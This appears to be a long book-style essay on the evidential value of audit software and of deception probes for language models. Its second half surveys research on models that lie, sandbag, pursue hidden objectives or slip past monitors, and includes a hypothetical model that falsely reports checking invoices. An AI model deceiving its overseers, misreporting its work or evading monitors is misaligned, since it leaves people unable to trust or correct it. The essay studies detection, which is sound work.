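US and international standards both distinguish procedures for assessing risk from procedures that respond to it. Auditors use risk assessment to identify where the accounts might be wrong. The responses include tests of details, in which an auditor examines particular items, such as the date, amount or contract terms of a sale.

Under AS 1105, the purpose of a procedure determines which kind it is. If an auditor analyses all of a company's sales to find out which new products matter most, she has only assessed risk. But the same software can be used both to assess risk and to test the accounts. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor analyses a company's purchases. She learns how much it pays to new suppliers, which helps her assess risk, and she matches every payment to an approved order and an invoice, which tests whether the expenses are real. The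 amended standard allows her to count one procedure for both purposes if she achieves each of them.

A flag that only marks an entry as unusual therefore helps the auditor decide where to do further work. It is evidence in the broad sense that she uses it to reach her conclusions, but it doesn't test whether the transaction took place. A failed match is closer to direct evidence of error because it comes from comparing two records of the same sale. If an invoice is for 500 chairs and the delivery note is for 300, the discrepancy supports a finding, provided both documents are reliable. The auditor still has to find out whether the other 200 chairs went out a day later.

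Under the amendments, the auditor investigates items flagged in a test of details as part of her response to risk. She must determine whether they show misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls, and a manager's explanation is not enough by itself. She may sometimes investigate items in groups. If hundreds of payments differ from their invoices only because exchange rates moved, and the contracts allow for this, she need not investigate each one separately.

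Some firms asked the PCAOB whether they could stop testing if the software checked every item and flagged nothing. The PCAOB declined to say that this would be enough. An auditor who has matched all invoiced quantities to shipped quantities may still need to examine a sample of customers' orders and payments, because the company produced both sets of figures. If she tests only specific items, she must also consider whether the rest could contain a material misstatement. The guidance in ISA 500 states more directly that testing specific items provides no evidence about the rest.

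The standards are thus broadly consistent with the earlier calculations, in which an alarm is a reason to inquire but rarely justifies a finding. They also rightly caution against relying on the absence of an alarm. In the example of the 200,000 entries, an auditor who treated every unflagged entry as honest would be right more than 99.9% of the time whether the program had missed 6 false entries or 86, so that accuracy would not show how many it had missed.

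### How six large firms certify their tools

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, has examined how firms decide whether a tool is fit to use. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) covers BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC, and describes their practice as they reported it in 2024. The FRC uses "certification" to mean the whole process of planning, testing, approving and maintaining a tool, which is meant to verify that the tool is reliable and suitable for audits.

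All six firms had such a process, though some had no written policy for it. They all tested whether a tool worked as intended and gave reliable outputs from the data it received, for instance by comparing its output with what they expected or by reviewing its code. Many firms also tried new tools on a few audits first. Some firms had older tools that had never been formally certified, although they said they had tested these tools when introducing them.

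After approval, the firms mostly checked a tool again only if somebody changed it. One required a new certification at least every three years, and two asked the people responsible for each tool to confirm annually that nothing significant had changed. Waiting for a change makes sense when a program's only likely fault is a new bug, but it makes less sense for a program that looks for fraud, because dishonest managers can change their methods while the program stays the same.

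The firms monitored only some of the more widely used tools, and mainly counted how many teams used them, typically for licensing. The FRC found "no formal monitoring performed by the firms to quantify the audit quality impact", which means the firms had no systematic way of telling whether audits with a given tool were better than audits without it. This finding does not show that the tools were bad or that the firms had tested nothing.

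The firms were already using machine learning on full sets of journal entries but had not yet adapted their certification to it. They acknowledged that it brought risks their existing checks might miss, such as unsuitable training data or results that nobody could explain. The FRC urged them to update their certification as soon as possible and to develop measures of the tools' effect on quality.

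The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), published with the review, deals with documentation. Auditors must record their use of an AI tool in the file for each audit, but the firm can centrally store much of the information on how it developed the tool. According to a press report reposted by the accountants' website caalley, the FRC said firms had begun to modernise their oversight since the review started. In 2026 the law firm DAC Beachcroft still described formal guidance on AI as limited and said the FRC was monitoring developments. Some firms may have started to measure outcomes in the meantime, which the FRC has encouraged, but it has not required any particular measure.

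### Reliable programs that nobody can follow

Like auditors, scientists who use computer simulations have to trust programs they can't check line by line. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) addresses this problem. A simulation, such as one that predicts the course of an epidemic, takes far more steps than any person could survey. If scientists had to follow every step to be justified in believing a result, they would hardly ever be justified.

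Their solution, computational reliabilism, adapts Goldman's theory. It holds that a belief about the results of a simulation is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. Applied to audit software, this would mean an auditor needn't understand how the program works.

Goldman did not require anyone to show that a reliable process is reliable. Durán and Formanek depart from him here because scientists spend much of their time doing so. A researcher can be justified in believing a result without such proof, but she must give reasons if she claims that the methods used to test the simulation are reliable. Those reasons may depend on further methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

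They name four sources of reasons to think a simulation is reliable. The strongest is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly carries out its mathematical model, and validation checks how well the model matches the world. The six firms' tests of code and output sound mostly like verification. They would amount to validation if the firms had run the tools on ledgers whose false entries they already knew, but the FRC does not say where the expected outputs came from.

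Another source is robustness, which means that differently built models give the same result. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and the other of whole regions, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but differed by 5% to 10% of the population on how many people would catch the disease. The agreement makes it less likely that the timing is a quirk of either model. An audit firm could run two programs on one ledger, but if both are built on the assumption that false entries are unusual, both will miss the manager's Friday sales.

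A history of successes and failures with similar programs also counts, but using it requires knowing which uses succeeded, and the number of teams that have used a tool doesn't show that. Durán and Formanek's remaining source is expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic. They give it more weight in fields such as climate science, where data for validation are scarce. Such data are also scarce in auditing, since successful frauds may stay hidden for years. The firms involve specialists in audit methods when they certify a tool, but those specialists also learn mostly from frauds that were caught.

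### Why accuracy in a test may not be enough

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. Under his earlier principle, a reliable simulation was enough for justification, but he now holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. He groups the signs of reliability into technical performance, the use of established scientific knowledge, and critical scrutiny by the relevant community.

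His main example of a program that passes only the technical test is a 2016 neural network. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a program separates two groups. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, so the original network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

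The score means that, for two photographs picked at random, one from each group, the network would have about a 95% chance of ranking them correctly. Durán takes it to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly, but his objection doesn't depend on this reading. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's makers used no theory connecting these with the shape of a face. He therefore thinks they weren't justified in believing that somebody was a criminal, however accurate the network was.

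That is an odd position for a reliabilist, because if the network could pick out criminals in the general population nearly every time, a simple reliabilist would have to accept its verdicts, with or without a theory. Durán's requirement is easier to defend as advice about evidence. A high score on one collection of photographs gives little reason to expect the same accuracy elsewhere unless something explains why the method should work. Likewise, an auditor has more reason to trust a journal program if it checks for known ways of inflating profits than if it has only done well on one company's ledger.

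Durán also points out that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded commercially in the US, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' judgments. The local doctors might have been wrong, but the example still supports a practice that the FRC praised at two firms, which ran a further UK certification on tools that their global network had already certified. Some firms did no extra UK testing, though they would typically have contributed to the global tests.

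Even an accurate prediction can mislead the people who use it. Durán describes a program that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The statistics were correct, but the doctors assumed the program was comparing patients who received the same care, when those with asthma received different care. An auditor could make a similar mistake with a program that gives a subsidiary a low risk score because its entries rarely needed correction in past audits. An accountant there might have corrected them before the auditors arrived. If she has since left, the low score is no reason to skip the subsidiary.

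### The auditor and the software together

*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) accepts much of computational reliabilism but argues that it locates reliability in the wrong place. A program displays a result and a person then forms a belief, and the whole process must be reliable, including what happens in the person's head.

They use the example of a rescue robot that helps police search buildings for radioactive material. Its screen might label an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced officer may conclude that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows how such systems fail will be more careful. The robot also draws a radiation map that is designed for solid sources. An officer who doesn't know this might believe that a laboratory contaminated with radioactive gas is safe. The same output can thus be part of a reliable process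 for one person and an unreliable one for another.

This brings the theory closer to Goldman, who asked whether the believer's own step from the signal to the conclusion was reliable. It also shows why certifying a program isn't enough to establish whether an audit is good. Suppose the program flags 90% of false entries. An auditor who recognises 80% of those false entries when she investigates will catch 72% of all false entries. A hurried colleague using the same program who recognises only 30% will catch 27%.

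A tool's limitations are therefore among the most important things for its users to know. Only two of the six firms recorded them in the certification documents. Others said they explained them in training and guidance where relevant, but firms usually offered formal training only for tools that many teams would use.

### Whether high stakes raise the bar for belief

Schmidt and Blatt also object that computational reliabilism doesn't say how often a process must be right to count as reliable. They argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. This is a form of pragmatic encroachment, the view that practical matters can affect whether a person knows something or is justified in believing it.

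The usual illustration is a case about a bank. On Friday you plan to deposit a cheque, but the queue is long. You remember that the bank opens on Saturdays, so you go home, and it will be open. If missing the deposit would cost you only a small fine, people tend to say you know the bank will be open. If missing it would be disastrous, they tend to say you don't know until you have checked the hours. Your memory is equally good in both versions, so the difference seems to come from the stakes.

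Purists hold that only truth-related factors, such as evidence or reliability, can affect knowledge. They can reply that the stakes change what you should do. Suppose your memory makes it 95% likely that the bank will be open, and queuing would take time you value at £10. If missing the deposit means a £20 fine, going home has an expected cost of £1, and you should go home. If it means losing a £200,000 house, the expected cost is £10,000, and you should queue. The probability is 95% in both cases, but higher stakes raise the probability you need before you should go home.

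The purist still has to explain why "I know it will be open, but I'd better check" sounds wrong. One explanation is that people who say they know something usually imply that nobody needs to check it, so the remark is misleading even if it is true. Defenders of encroachment will answer that there is little point in calling something knowledge if you can't rely on it when it matters.

The purist's account works better for auditors because a single threshold for belief can't both rise and fall with the stakes. As in the earlier calculations, a larger possible loss lowers the threshold for investigating, while a more harmful accusation raises the threshold for making one. Schmidt and Blatt recognise part of this when they suggest separate limits for false positives and false negatives, but those limits are hard to set without considering what someone will do with each result.

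Their practical advice holds on either view. A firm should test a tool more thoroughly when more depends on it, and be able to explain more fully why it trusts the tool. Most of the six firms said they put all centrally certified tools through the same process, whatever their risk or impact. That could be acceptable if the process were demanding enough for the riskiest tool, but then it would be wasteful for the rest.

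### What a certificate passes on

Few auditors could test a machine-learning program themselves. Schmidt and Blatt think most users can't either and have to depend on certifiers, by which they mean institutions that apply recognised standards and are open to constant expert scrutiny. Certifiers need a description of the system's main parts, the problems its developers foresee and what the developers have done about them. In some cases, certifiers should also run something like a clinical trial with the people who will use the system.

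The audit firms' certifiers differ from this ideal. They belong to the firm that wants to use the tool, and most tools come from the firm itself or its global network. The detailed records stay at the centre, so outsiders other than the regulator have little chance to criticise them. An in-house team may still do honest and competent work, since a firm that misses a large fraud can lose its reputation. But an auditor should ask how likely she would be to receive a certificate if the tool were bad, just as she should ask this about the Post Office manager's assurance.

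The answer depends on what is wrong with the tool. Suppose that half of all journal programs are good, 20% have faulty code, and 30% are misconceived, meaning that they work as designed but miss most fraud because fraud in real ledgers doesn't look unusual. A certifier who checks only that programs work as intended passes 95% of the good ones, 5% of the faulty ones and 95% of the misconceived ones. Suppose a tester then plants false entries in a copy of a real ledger, and 90% of the good programs but only 10% of the others find enough of them to pass.

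| Kind of program | Before certification | Certified | Certified and passed the planted-entry test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 62% | 94% |
| Faulty code | 20% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Works as intended but misses most fraud | 30% | 37% | 6% |

The certificate gives the auditor a good reason to believe that the program has no serious bugs. It gives her almost no information about whether a bug-free program finds fraud. The certifier doesn't know that either, though his certificate may make her feel that she does. Misconceived programs also make up a larger share of the certified programs than of the original group.

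More signatures don't help if they all depend on the same test. A partner may trust the audit team, who trust the UK certification, which relies on the global one. If nobody in that chain has validated the program, the partner has no more evidence that it works than a single signature would provide. Durán and Formanek could not say in general where the chain of reliable methods ends, but for a fraud detector it has to include validation somewhere.

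Planted entries are an imperfect substitute for real fraud. If the tester makes them all conspicuous, perhaps because he shares the designers' idea of what fraud looks like, the misconceived programs will pass as well. He must also count false alarms, which Wheetley failed to do in Aldo's training. Firms could also run the program on old ledgers to see whether it would have caught frauds that came to light later. These tests would be harder, but they would still leave out frauds that nobody discovered.

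A reliabilist can say that an auditor who trusts a certified program is justified if she and the program together are reliable, even without such tests. An evidentialist will ask what the certificate supports, given what the auditor knows about how her firm awards it. A new employee might reasonably assume that certification includes a check on how much fraud the program catches. If she then reads the FRC's review, she learns that her firm may never have measured this, which partly undercuts her reason for trusting the entries the program doesn't flag. She still has good reason to investigate the entries it does flag, because each investigation produces its own evidence. She needs other evidence about the unflagged entries before she can sign the audit report.

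## Deception probes in audits of language models

It is harder for a tester to plant a lie than a false ledger entry, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. This matters for auditors of large language models, programs that generate text one word or part of a word at a time. An auditor may want to know whether a model is lying when it reports on its own work or denies having a goal that its developers never intended. Some researchers hope to find out with deception probes, detectors that use a model's internal calculations, alone or together with its words.

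### How a linear probe works

While a model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. It does so in a series of layers, each working on the results of the one before. A linear probe takes the activations at one layer, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The activations are a₁ to aₙ, the weights are w₁ to wₙ, and b is a constant. The probe's makers choose the weights and the constant by logistic regression, a statistical method for finding the values that best separate two groups of labelled examples. To score a whole answer, they average the scores of its words. The probe raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold, which they often set so that 1% of ordinary conversations produce an alarm.

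*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way of making labelled examples for a deception probe. Experimenters instruct the model, "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world," and supply the start of a reply, such as "The blue whale is the". They then repeat this with "deceptive" in place of "honest". They leave out the end of the sentence, which would make it true or false, so the two examples differ only in the instruction. The labels therefore record which instruction the model received, not whether it deceived anybody.

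### From 96% to 73%

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported results for a probe of this kind on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on simple facts and tested it on more elaborate scenarios, in which the model concealed insider trading, deliberately did badly on safety tests or played a deceptive role. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the probe had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC, the measure on which the face-sorting network scored 0.954, is here the chance that a random deceptive answer scores higher than a random honest one. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers.

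Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the published code did not match the method. The threshold should have been set so that 1% of ordinary conversations had an average score above it, but the code set it from the scores of individual words, pooled across conversations. After they corrected this, the hit rate on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

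A hit rate of 73.2% with a false-alarm rate of 1% still gives a likelihood ratio of about 73. But the 1% comes from ordinary conversations, which differ from an audit in which a model is questioned about its conduct. Natarajan and colleagues note that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and that later researchers found it often flagged fiction and role-play. If it flagged 20% of the honest answers in an audit, with the same hit rate, the likelihood ratio would be below 4.

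A probe with a high AUROC can also have a low hit rate at low false-alarm rates, as *AgentDecept* (2026) shows for models that carry out tasks with software tools. The experimenters fed transcripts of Google's Gemini into another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied a probe to GLM's activations. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 for falsification, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsified runs at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%.

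Those false-alarm rates are per turn of a conversation, while the hit rates are per run. If an honest run had 20 turns, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of honest runs would contain at least one false alarm. If one alarm were enough to flag a run, the probe would flag honest and falsified runs almost equally often. An auditor therefore needs to know whether a false-alarm rate is per turn or per run.

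### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

Probes do best on the kind of lie they were trained on. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on four models that had followed an instruction to answer simple factual questions falsely. With the most data and the fullest access to the models' activations, the average AUROC was 0.99 for new lies of that kind but 0.67 for other kinds. The probes for two of the models did no better than chance on a test in which a user claims to be making a weapon and the model may respond with a wrong answer. More training data often made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because it fitted the probes more closely to the original kind.

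Natarajan and colleagues found that the instructions used to make the training examples accounted for about 71% of the variation in how well probes performed, while the choice of layer accounted for under 3%. Across ten sets of test cases, the standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best general-purpose alternative gave 0.721. Using the best instructions for each test set gave 0.797, but the experimenters chose them after seeing the results. An auditor could do something similar only if she knew in advance what sort of deception to look for.

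On one test set, the standard probe's AUROC was only 0.374. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to give honest answers higher deception scores than dishonest ones. The probe may simply have learned something that accompanies deception in its training examples but honesty elsewhere. *The Truth Was Never Gone* notes that such results are easily read as signs that a model has learned to hide what it knows or has stopped representing it.

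*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) lists four explanations for why probes do well on standard tests but badly on different material. The signal of deception may be easy to mask, or it may be spread over several patterns of activation, so that one weighted sum captures only part of it. The probe may be detecting something that only correlates with deception, or it may have been trained on too narrow a range of examples. The remedies differ, since more varied examples would help with the last problem but might not help with a signal that is easy to mask.

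Some recent results are better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes with monitors that judge text, using models that began to sabotage a task partway through. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe for each model flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than the text monitors or the model's own reports did. On one large model, the probe beat the strongest outside monitor by 25 to 28 percentage points. In another test, models answered multiple-choice questions to establish their beliefs and were then pressured to change their answers. The probes could often detect whether the new answer matched the earlier belief.

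### Whether the test cases are lies

When a probe misses a supposed lie, either the probe or the label may be wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers often can't tell which. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve some goal. Validating a detector of strategic deception requires cases that testers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they think such cases are lacking, for three reasons.

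A model may give a misleading answer out of habit, without planning to deceive. One of their examples is a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from the other countries more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have been planning to conceal the reason for its decisions, or it might have acquired a habit of describing some people harshly. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the model could infer about its reader and see whether its descriptions changed.

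Test cases may also count role-play as deception. One prompt in MASK, a widely used set of test cases, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, which MASK counts as dishonest. But it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as in fiction. When Smith and colleagues showed it MASK prompts and asked who had probably written them, it very often guessed an AI researcher. An actor who speaks false lines on stage is not lying to the audience, and the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone either.

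Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Testers often establish a belief in one conversation and assume that the model keeps it in the next. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very hard to make Gemini drop this identity, even though a simple request to stop role-playing almost always worked with the MASK prompts. When they instead told Gemini to pretend to be Qwen, asking it to stop role-playing worked again. They concluded that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed its belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was sincere, though false.

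Labeling mistakes distort the measured rates. Cooney and colleagues had a model review the Llama answers in a well-known set of test cases, and it disagreed with 34% of the labels that marked an answer as a lie. The reviewing model may also have been wrong. But if a third of the answers labeled as lies were honest mistakes, a perfect lie detector would appear to miss a third of the lies in the set.

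There may not always be a correct label for an answer. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. Several combinations of beliefs and goals may predict a chatbot's behaviour equally well, particularly if it only produces text. This is a problem for reliabilists as well as testers, because if it is indeterminate whether some answers are lies, a probe's reliability is indeterminate too. The hotel bwork doesn't raise this problem, because each bill is either forged or not, so the share of red marks that are correct is definite.

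### Five ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues discuss five workarounds, which they consider useful but insufficient.

One option is to look for statements the model believes are false, instead of deceptive intent. Such statements are easier to produce, and a model that lies strategically will usually have to make one. But testers still need to know what the model believes, so they face the same doubts about reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs. A detector of these statements would also miss deception by omission.

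Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and testers could use it to label cases as honest or deceptive. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But if it deceives the user without writing this down, testers will wrongly label the case as honest. They could then validate a detector only for deception that the model puts into words, and a more capable model may be able to deceive without doing so.

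Researchers can also train a model to have a particular belief and then to lie about it. They still have to check that the training produced the belief, and they need the same kinds of evidence for this as with any other model. If they have trained the model to hide the belief, asking the model about it no longer helps. They can look for the belief's effects on other behaviour, but only some beliefs have suitable effects.

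Studying deception that arises in ordinary tasks avoids some artificiality. A model doing a programming task can take actions that contradict its words, which is better evidence of deception than two conflicting statements. But such cases have more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in them at all.

The remaining option is to hope that a detector trained on simple lies will also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody can show that it works, and a developer will want evidence before taking a costly step such as withdrawing a model.

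They also suggest a test that does not need a label for each statement. Two equally good players compete at a game in which lying sometimes helps a player win, and one of them has a lie detector. If that player wins much more than half the games, the detector is providing useful information. The testers would have to vary the game, since the detector might only have learned which role a player had.

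### Models with a planted flaw

The nearest equivalent to a planted ledger entry is a model with a planted flaw, which researchers call a model organism. In a 2025 study, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective and refuse to confess it. The objective involved behaving in whatever way would earn high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, while a team that could only send it questions and read the answers did not.

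Anthropic knew the right answer because it had planted the objective, so this was a real validation exercise. But it tested a whole investigation, and a team's success doesn't show how accurate any one of its tools was. The exercise does give some reason to think that the model had adopted the objective and wasn't just repeating particular responses. Cooney and colleagues consider the evidence for this among the strongest in the field, because the model also exploited reward-model biases that Anthropic had held back from training.

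They found much weaker evidence for seven families of openly available model organisms. Some of these models perform badly unless a password is present, which could be a reflex. The makers of one family wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). If a model doesn't know that it is underperforming, its denial is not a lie, so a probe that doesn't flag the denial has not made a mistake.

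Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 models of their own. They trained some to believe that the user was a woman, to reason accordingly, and to deny knowing the user's gender if asked. To check that the belief affected more than the denials, they gave the models tasks whose answers depend on the user's gender, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb's spelling depends on the speaker's gender. The newer of their two base models acted as if the user was a woman in 78% of these tasks, and the older in 60%. They trained other models to do badly on mathematics questions in English, and these models reasoned about doing so on 94% of unfamiliar problems.

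The researchers then tested four detectors and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.50 on average.

| Detector | Models instructed to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
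| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, another model that judged the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. That score is probably too high, because the researchers kept only answers in which the chain of thought showed the belief.

The drop has more than one cause. When the researchers instructed an ordinary model to conceal the user's gender, Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe did no better than chance, so it seems unsuited to this kind of lie even when the model hasn't been trained to lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, which suggests that training a model to lie weakened that probe.

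Cooney and colleagues also point out a circularity. To prove that a model is lying, its makers have to show what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can expose. Unlike Roxanne, who checked her fuel gauge against itself, they check the detector against another source, but their sample leaves out the best-hidden lies.

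### A competition to detect lies

Aletheia's Quest, a competition held in July 2026, provided a larger set of labelled cases. EleutherAI, a research group that took part, reports that 19 teams tried to detect lies by models from three families, including versions trained to lie in different styles. On one track, teams could question the suspect model and use a smaller model as a judge. On the other, they could also examine the suspect's activations. The organisers determined what a model believed by asking it repeatedly without pressure to lie, and counted a later answer as a lie if it contradicted that belief.

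Judging the text worked surprisingly well. EleutherAI's best text-based detector had the judge answer each question itself, break the suspect model's reply into separate claims and decide whether they were honest. It reached an average AUROC of 0.926 on the two sets of cases in the public ranking, and adding information from inside the suspect model raised this to 0.945. On the last day, another team reached about 0.95 without such information and 0.97 with it. The organisers' probes averaged between 0.57 and 0.64.

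These scores share some weaknesses with other substitutes for known deception. One of the two sets was so easy that a simple judge scored 0.961 on it, although the same judge did little better than chance on the other. Teams could submit a new detector every 30 minutes and adjust it to the public cases, so the organisers reserved hidden cases for the final ranking. The definition of a lie was also broad. In a related set of test cases with the same definition, one reply that counts as a lie correctly places Ankara in Turkey, announces that it will now be deceptive, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg.

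After the competition, EleutherAI tried five of its linear probes on a wider range of cases. Each probe did very well on some cases but was significantly reversed on at least one, giving honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones. The group had used only one probe in its final entry, and only where the suspect had used tools and the judge found no factual claims to check.

### After an alarm

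Suppose a company has a model check 500 invoices, and the model reports that it checked them all. An auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the report is a lie and runs a probe on it. The table shows how likely a lie would be given the probe's result, assuming a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Hit rate | Source of the figure | Chance of a lie after an alarm | Chance of a lie after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
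| 96% | Goldowsky-Dill's published result | 96% | 1% |
| 73% | The same result as Cooney and colleagues corrected it | 95% | 6% |
| 19% | *AgentDecept* at the stricter threshold | 83% | 17% |
| 5% | Implied by a balanced accuracy of 0.52 | 56% | 19% |

A probe's alarm can be evidence of deception even if the probe catches few lies, as long as it flags true statements even less often. If the auditor knows from computer logs that the model's reports on earlier jobs were true, she can estimate this false-alarm rate by running the probe on them. Those reports are the same kind of statement, from the same model, as the report she is auditing, and true reports are much easier to find than proven lies.

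Until she has done this, she should allow for the possibility that the probe doesn't work on such reports. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the probe has a hit rate of 73% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, or that it flags 10% of reports at random. An alarm then raises the probability of a lie from 20% to about 65%, instead of 95%, by the same calculation as for the receipt program.

She could usually discount the possibility that the receipt program was reversed, but probes have repeatedly turned out to be reversed on new material. If she gives each of the first two possibilities 45% and leaves 10% for a completely reversed probe, an alarm raises the probability only to about 43%. A reversed probe would flag most of the true reports in her check, so even a small check would largely remove this worry.

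Suppose the probe is accurate on real deception, though its makers have tested it only on instructed lies and role-play. A simple reliabilist will say that the auditor is justified in believing the alarm if beliefs formed this way are mostly true, whatever the tests covered. That verdict again depends on how one describes the process by which she forms her belief. An evidentialist will say that the tests give her some reason to suspect a lie, but that she needs a further reason to think that lies about invoices resemble the ones in the tests.

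The auditor is better placed than Norman, who had no evidence that his clairvoyance worked. But if she has read about the models trained to lie, she also has a partial undercutting defeater. A reliabilist who accepts defeaters could say that this defeater removes her justification even though the probe is accurate. A good result from her own check could restore her justification.

In either case she has a reason to check the log of which invoices the model opened. If it opened only 300, she can report, without relying on the probe, that its statement was false. That would not show that the model lied, because it may have lost track, just as a shortfall at a post office did not show theft. The company can have the other 200 invoices checked without waiting to find out whether the model lied.

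This use of a probe fits what Cooney and colleagues call the weak hope for lie detectors, that they can help as one of several auditing tools. A detector may fulfill this hope even if it responds to misconduct in general rather than specifically to lies.

### After silence

A developer may want to argue that a model has no dangerous hidden goal because it denied having one and the probe did not flag the denial. Cooney and colleagues call this the "strong hope". Their example is the claim that, with at least 95% probability, a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They conclude that current detectors cannot support such claims.

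As the table shows, the absence of an alarm is evidence against a lie only to the extent that a lie would probably have caused one, so its value depends mainly on the hit rate. If the initial chance of a lie is 20% and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the hit rate must be at least 79% for getting no alarm to lower that chance to 5%. The published rate of 96% meets this requirement, but the corrected rate of 73% does not. For the models trained to lie, getting no alarm hardly changes the probability of a lie.

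The auditor can't measure the probe's hit rate the way she measured its false-alarm rate, because she would need known lies of the relevant kind. This is the same labelling problem as before, and it affects her conclusions more when the probe doesn't fire than when it does.

Further tests without an alarm may add little evidence that the model is honest. Suppose the model makes ten similar statements that are either all honest or all lies, and the probe flags none of them. If a probe with a 73% hit rate missed each lie independently, ten misses in a row would be almost impossible, and the auditor could be nearly certain that the statements were honest. But suppose there is a 50% chance that the probe can't detect this kind of lie at all and flags 1% of everything. The first result without an alarm then lowers the probability of lying from 20% to about 14%, and ten lower it to about 11%. More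 such results won't lower it further, because a probe that can't detect these lies flags them no more often than honest statements.

A model might also recognise an evaluation of lie detectors, make its lies easy to detect there, and tell subtler ones later. The measured hit rate would then be higher than the hit rate in later use. Cooney and colleagues, who raise this possibility, know of no study of it in lie detection, though researchers have seen advanced models behave strategically in other evaluations.

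If lies are rare, an auditor who believes every statement a deception probe doesn't flag will nearly always be right, even if the probe is useless. A reliabilist may then call her beliefs justified, though the probe does nothing to make them more accurate. If she gives the lack of a flag as her reason for believing a statement, an evidentialist will say that her belief rests on the wrong evidence, even if the rarity of lies supports it.

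### When two signals share an error

Suppose that, after the alarm raised the probability of a lie to 65%, the auditor finds a passage in the model's chain of thought about skipping the remaining invoices and reporting them as done. If such a passage is 20 times as likely when the report is a lie as when it isn't, and the passage and the alarm are related only through whether the report is a lie, the probability rises to about 97%. But the model processes its chain of thought before it writes the report, so the passage itself may have set off the probe. If the passage was the only cause of the alarm, the alarm adds no evidence beyond the passage, and the probability is about 83%. For instance, the passage might be part of an imagined example of how not to do the job, in which case both signals would be misleading for the same reason.

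Two detectors can share an error even if they come from different companies. EleutherAI demonstrated part of the mechanism with trivia questions. It chose 60 that a Gemma model had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that the model had got wrong every time, then paired all 120 with the same reply, which denied knowing the answer. The reply therefore couldn't show which denials were false, yet three judge models separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. When the researchers removed the reply and measured only whether a judge could answer the question, that measure separated the groups with an AUROC of about 0.82.

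The judges seem to have inferred what Gemma knew from their own knowledge, which works because language models learn from much of the same text. But this can fail if further training has removed a fact from the suspect model. Two judges with that knowledge may then both mistake an honest denial for a lie. The second judge's agreement would be weak corroboration because it would rest on the same mistaken assumption as the first judge's verdict.

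Two probes may not be independent either. The instructions used in training account for most of the variation in performance, so probes that share those instructions are likely to miss similar cases even if they use different layers. Combining a probe with a text judge is more promising, but the auditor should still check what the probe measures. In *AgentDecept*, it measured a second model's activations as that model processed the suspect's transcript, which is closer to a second judgment of the same text than to a measurement of the suspect's own activations.

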